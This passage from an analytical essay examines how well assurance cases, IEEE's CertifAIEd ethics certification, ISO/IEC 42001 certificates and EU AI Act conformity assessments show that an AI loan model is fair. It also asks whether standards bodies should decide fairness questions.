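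Porter and colleagues expect people to settle such questions through reflective equilibrium. To stop the most powerful interests from dominating, they want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its purpose. These safeguards are sensible, but the discussion may still not end in agreement. When repayment rates differ, no useful model can satisfy both applicants who want equal approval rates and applicants who want equalised odds, and each side may have a reasonable objection to the other's choice.

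Porter and colleagues don't say what should happen then. If the top claim fails, the bank can't use the model and goes back to its previous method, perhaps loan officers' intuition, which some applicants might have even better reasons to reject. The case should therefore compare the model with the realistic alternative.

Participation can at least improve the evidence about what people want. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) presents a prototype that lets people without AI training turn their own ideas of fairness into criteria. They can use existing metrics, combine them or create new ones, and immediately apply the resulting criteria to a system. Those criteria would support the bank's claim about its own criteria better than the minutes of a meeting would. They might also sharpen the disagreement, since earlier research that the paper cites found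 that these people's ideas of fairness often differ from experts' usual practice. The bank would still have to choose, but its case could record which criteria it rejected and who had wanted them.

### Are assurance cases better than checklists?

None of the papers presenting the three methods reports a trial comparing assurance cases with checklists. The two also overlap in practice. Zhou and Chen criticise checklists for their yes-or-no answers, but use a more detailed checklist to collect evidence for their own assurance cases.

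Even for safety cases, Burr and Leslie call the evidence of effectiveness inconclusive. They cite two reasons from the safety researchers Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli. Industries use safety cases mainly where accidents are severe but rare, so there are too few accidents for useful statistics. Industries also write safety cases in very different ways, which makes it hard to tell what helped.

The rarity of accidents is less of an obstacle for fairness, because a bank makes thousands of decisions and researchers can plant faults in a model. They could give 40 teams the same loan model with ten hidden faults, such as good payers recorded as defaulters or test applications that leaked into the training data. Given equal time, half the teams would write an assurance case and half would fill in a checklist, and the researchers would count the faults each team found. Porter and colleagues say one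 sign of their pattern's success would be that it helps people find issues other methods miss. The Dora workshops could not test this, because no second team examined Dora with another method.

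## What does an ethics certificate attest?

A bank that has written an argument for its loan model can ask an outsider to judge the argument and issue a certificate, for example through IEEE's CertifAIEd programme. A CertifAIEd certificate is mainly evidence that a company has documented how it manages the ethical risks of one version of a product. It gives the public almost no information about how the product treats people. Certificates for a company's management system cover even less of the product. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems.

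### How CertifAIEd works

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four stages:

1. **Enquiry.** The company meets an authorised assessor, describes its product and agrees the scope of the assessment.
2. **Ethical profiling.** The company and the assessor agree which human values the product affects and how strongly. The resulting risk profile determines which sets of criteria apply. There are four sets, on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.
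3. **Assessment.** The company collects evidence for each criterion, and the assessor explains the criteria and comments on the evidence. The company then submits a *Case for Ethics*, a document that sets out how the product meets the criteria.
4. **Certification.** A separate certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and related material and writes a report. If the product passes, the certifier grants the mark and adds the product to a registry.

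The assessor coaches the company through the process, so it makes sense for a separate certifier to make the final decision. But the certifier reviews documents, and IEEE's description doesn't mention the certifier testing the product.

The risk profile also sets the product's impact level. Low-impact products have to meet the fewest requirements, medium-impact products more, and high-impact products all of them. A product is high-impact if it is likely to harm people's health, safety, security or welfare. The loan model would probably be high-impact, since a wrongful refusal can harm an applicant's welfare.

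IEEE organises each set of criteria around *drivers*, which promote a quality such as transparency, and *inhibitors*, which work against it. Transparency has six drivers, including clear governance and making people aware that they are dealing with a machine. Its three inhibitors are attempts to hide a system's side effects, fear of legal liability, and protection of trade secrets. IEEE included inhibitors because poor management or a lack of staff can undermine good intentions.

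Each driver and inhibitor has requirements, which are either mandatory or recommended. IEEE's published transparency criteria contain 28 requirements, and all but two are mandatory. The two recommended ones are for the company to simulate how the system will operate and to model its interactions, and they are among the few that concern behaviour. All the published bias requirements are mandatory.

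The assessor scores the evidence from 1 (does not meet the requirements) to 5 (excels). A score of 3 is usually enough to pass, though a particularly risky element may need a higher one. Each score is an "aggregate" of how well the company meets lower-level goals, but the published criteria give no formula for it. If it were a plain average, a company with scores of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 on those goals would average 3 and pass. A second check, for "critical findings", might catch the two failures, depending on what the assessor considers critical.

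### What the published criteria leave out

IEEE warns that these documents are not IEEE standards, which means they haven't gone through its usual consensus process. It supplies them "with all faults". They also cover only the top level of a three-level hierarchy of criteria, so a reader can't tell exactly what a certified company had to prove.

The impact markings are also puzzling. IEEE marks every published transparency requirement as low-impact and every published bias requirement as high-impact. Read literally, these markings exempt low-impact and medium-impact products from all the published bias requirements. The more detailed levels may fill this gap.

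The mark also does not certify conformity with IEEE 7000, 7001 or 7003. The certification company TÜV SÜD (2024) says the criteria derive from IEEE 7000-2021, but IEEE dates the programme to 2018 and lists none of the three standards among the sources for its transparency and bias criteria. A certified product could therefore be at level 0 for end users on the IEEE 7001 scale.

### Two requirements applied to the loan model

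One of the transparency drivers, "confidence in system behavior", has eight requirements. The bank must design a system that behaves consistently and predictably in various environments, record and correct any deviations, and tell users about changes. It must also log the outcome for every input and regularly send the logs to a central server for audit. IEEE asks for evidence such as a user manual, accuracy figures, the logs and audit reports.

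The logs are the most valuable item, because an auditor who also knew the applicants' groups could use them to calculate each group's approval rate. But the bank wouldn't have to log its reasons, although the upper levels of IEEE 7001 require this. The demand for consistency also does little to ensure fairness, since a model that approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B every month is consistent.

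IEEE's bias criteria include a driver called "system behavior monitoring". The bank must track the model's outcomes for bias over a suitable period and have an intervention plan with specified triggers. The evidence includes an assessment of the monitoring method, a justification for the chosen bias thresholds, contract clauses that name who is accountable, a log of complaints, and successful tests against benchmarks.

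A bank with a sequential betting test could do well here by setting the limit at a ratio of 0.8, simulating how long an alarm would take, and naming the manager who would switch off the model. But IEEE sets no limit here either, so the assessor would have to decide whether to accept a second bank's limit of 0.6. IEEE acknowledges that nobody can avoid bias completely and that designers have to balance requirements, but gives no rule for balancing them.

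### Is the evidence about the process or the product?

The published bias criteria list 28 items of evidence. By a reasonable count, five are clearly measurements or tests of what the system does, and two others might be. The remaining 21 are records of what the organisation did, decided or plans to do.

| Goal | Process evidence | Behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance | Organisation chart, designated posts, legal compliance | None |
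| Clear purpose | Intended use, diagrams, list of potential biases | Test results for the performance threshold |
| Fit with the context | Channels for feedback in local languages | Tests on local data |
| Justified use of protected attributes | Which attributes the system uses, why, and what would happen without them | None |
| Monitoring | Triggers, contracts, complaints log | Benchmark tests; possibly simulations |
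| Keeping bias acceptable | Intervention procedure, staff competence | Performance before and after interventions; evidence that the bias profile holds in each context |
| Open processes | Records of key decisions, procedure for access requests | Possibly audit reports on bias |

The row on context contains the best requirement. An organisation must adapt a system before moving it to a new setting, and IEEE adds that "all guarantees and tests must be revisited". The bank could not rely on its old results to extend its city model to a farming region. The scale here runs from 0 to 2, so the assessor only has to decide whether the bank conforms fully, partly or not at all.

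The evidence for transparency is also mostly documents, such as manuals, policies and notices to users. Another piece of evidence is the absence of court cases about the product's transparency, which is weak because people rarely sue over a system they don't know about.

Process evidence still has value, because a bank that has assigned someone to respond to an alarm is more likely to respond. IEEE is fairly precise when it describes the programme to a European audience, saying that certification assesses "ethics governance" during design and implementation. But the heading of IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* calls the programme "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI", which suggests a conclusion about the AI itself.

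### What the public can learn from a certificate

The best-documented case is a system at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility and transport group owned by the city of Vienna. It sorted more than 1,000 customer emails a day into about 15 categories, and a member of staff still read and answered every email. Dietmar Schabus, the company's data scientist, describes the system's assessment in IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*.

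Five IEEE experts rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They concluded that the overall risk was low and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. Because the risk was low, the company had to address only 43 of the criteria in that set. It wrote a 150-page Case for Ethics. The experts commented on each criterion and recommended certification.

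The risk rating seems reasonable, since the worst likely outcome is a slow reply. The 43 criteria included technical subjects such as error analysis, and the evidence included results of data analysis, strategy papers, screenshots and organisation charts (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022, in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*). But the public account includes no error rate. It also doesn't show whether the system misdirected more emails from people who write poor German. The bias criteria would cover that question, but the assessment did not include them. A reader considering the framework asked under Schabus's article to see the whole report, or at least the values and criteria, but no reply appears there.

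IEEE also described the result more broadly than the assessment justified. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) names the city as the holder of the mark, but the experts had assessed one email classifier.

The second documented certificate went to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose software automates customs clearance. TÜV SÜD's assessment took about a year and ended in summer 2024. A TÜV SÜD manager praised Digicust's goal of an application that is "demonstrably fairer and more trustworthy". The certifier's announcement gives no scores or test results showing that the software meets this goal.

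IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* identifies the product as DEXTER IDP, version 06.2024. Naming a version is good practice for a learned system. But if a bank retrained its model every month, the certified version would be about 12 versions out of date by the end of an assessment this long. The certificate confirms that the product met all applicable requirements "as detailed in the assessment report issued to the submitter", so outsiders would need that report to know what the requirements were. IEEE also disclaims any warranty or liability.

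It is hard to tell how many other products have the mark. IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists about 300 authorised assessors but gives no total for certified products. There may be many more than the two described here. IEEE has been much more open about who can assess products than about what the assessors found.

Buyers could also confuse the mark with a newer logo, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A licensed assessor can award this logo after a basic review, and the company pays $499 a year for each entry in a separate registry. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification. Full certification costs a further one-time fee of $2,999, minus the listing fee.

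Publishing a summary with every certificate would be a simple improvement. For the loan model, one page could list the version, the criteria sets, each score, the fairness measures with their confidence intervals, and the population tested, without revealing the model's weights. IEEE would have little basis for objecting on grounds of secrecy, because its own criteria forbid companies to cite trade secrets to avoid transparency.

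### Certifying the organisation instead

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify that the management system meets the standard.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers for this standard by September 2026. Accreditation makes certifiers more likely to apply the standard competently, but it doesn't change what they examine.

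A buyer could easily misread the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by Suprema, which makes access-control equipment that recognises faces and fingerprints. The certificate covers AI-based identity checks across two product lines. But according to a&s Adria's *Suprema Obtains ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*, the standard assesses organisational processes "rather than evaluating product performance". A door scanner could reject one ethnic group more often than another without invalidating the certificate, provided the company had followed its procedures.

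A bank could therefore hold this certificate while its loan model had an approval ratio of 0.76. The certificate would still give a regulator some reason to expect the bank to notice the problem and deal with it. A product certificate ought to give stronger evidence about the model, but CertifAIEd relies so heavily on process evidence that the two kinds of certificate differ less than you would expect from their names.

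### The EU's compulsory route

CertifAIEd and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but the AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. If the bank develops its own model and uses it under its own name, it is both the *provider* and the *deployer* (the Act's term for the organisation that uses a system).

As provider, the bank must examine its training and test data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures against them. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and its instructions must cover its accuracy and limitations. If a rejected applicant asks, the bank, as deployer, must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act sets no numerical limit for any of these requirements.

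Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The start date for the listed high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The start date for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

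The amendment also adds Article 4a, which widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters because EU law gives special protection to data about ethnic origin. If the bank could lawfully ask some applicants about their ethnic origin, it would have much better evidence than guesses from surnames.

Providers have to show that they meet the requirements through a *conformity assessment*. Who carries it out depends on the system:

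| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards (or specifications that the Commission has adopted); otherwise an outside *notified body* | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its existing safety law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

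The bank would therefore check its own quality management, technical documentation and monitoring plans, then sign a declaration of conformity. Authorities can inspect the documentation later and order corrections. The bank must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This rule is practical for frequent updates, but the plan should list the fairness tests each new version has to pass.

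*Harmonised standards* make this easier, because a provider that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and authorities can rebut it with evidence. A provider may use other methods, but must then show that they satisfy the law.

One of these standards, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management system that the Act requires. It matches the Act more closely than ISO/IEC 42001, which largely lets an organisation set its own objectives. EN 18286 creates the presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal, not when the European standards bodies publish it, so a provider should check for the citation before relying on it. Banks need the standard less than most companies do, because the Act lets them meet most of the quality-management duty through existing rules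 on financial governance. The presumption would cover the provider's procedures but not the fairness of its model, which falls under other standards, including the unfinished draft on bias.

### Should standards bodies decide what is fair?

The presumption gives private committees considerable power. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standardisation. Companies would follow the standards because interpreting broad legal duties for themselves would be riskier and more expensive. Yet the European standards bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, consumer groups often lacked the resources to take part, and the European Parliament had no binding veto over the standards.

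Standards bodies answer that their process is open. In a talk included in Neppel and colleagues' slides, Karl Grün of the Austrian standards body described it as transparent, inclusive and based on consensus among many kinds of stakeholders. In 2021, 4,454 Austrian experts nominated by 2,260 organisations took part. Grün also stressed that following a standard is voluntary. For harmonised standards, legislators set the essential requirements and the Commission asks the standards bodies to fill in the technical detail.

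The participation figures measure how many people are involved, not whose interests prevail. A bank can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, while a group of rejected applicants probably can't. The standards are legally voluntary, but that description understates their effect. A maker of face-recognition systems that ignores them must undergo an outside assessment, and any other provider that ignores them loses the presumption of conformity. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the critics' case in 2024, when it ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and ordered public access to four of them, mostly on toy safety.

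Legislators and engineers can divide the work well when legislators have already settled the question of values. If the law says a toy must not poison children, chemists can determine a safe limit for lead. But research can't determine whether a bank should equalise approval rates or error rates, because that choice depends on values.

In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) describe three ways standards bodies could handle ethical questions. They could answer the questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could record existing consensus, as one major body has usually done, but this can create a false sense of safety and leaves unresolved questions to developers or users. Laux and colleagues prefer the third option,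 which is for standards to require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide have the information they need.

The standards on bias mostly follow the second path, since they let the bank choose the measure even though it has a stake in the result. The third path suits what standards bodies do well. They can specify how to calculate an approval ratio, how large the sample must be and what the bank must publish, without deciding whether a ratio of 0.76 is acceptable.

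Disclosure is only useful if someone can act on it. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the system. Laux and colleagues' proposal would need a regulator, a court or an elected council with the power to reject a system after reading the figures.
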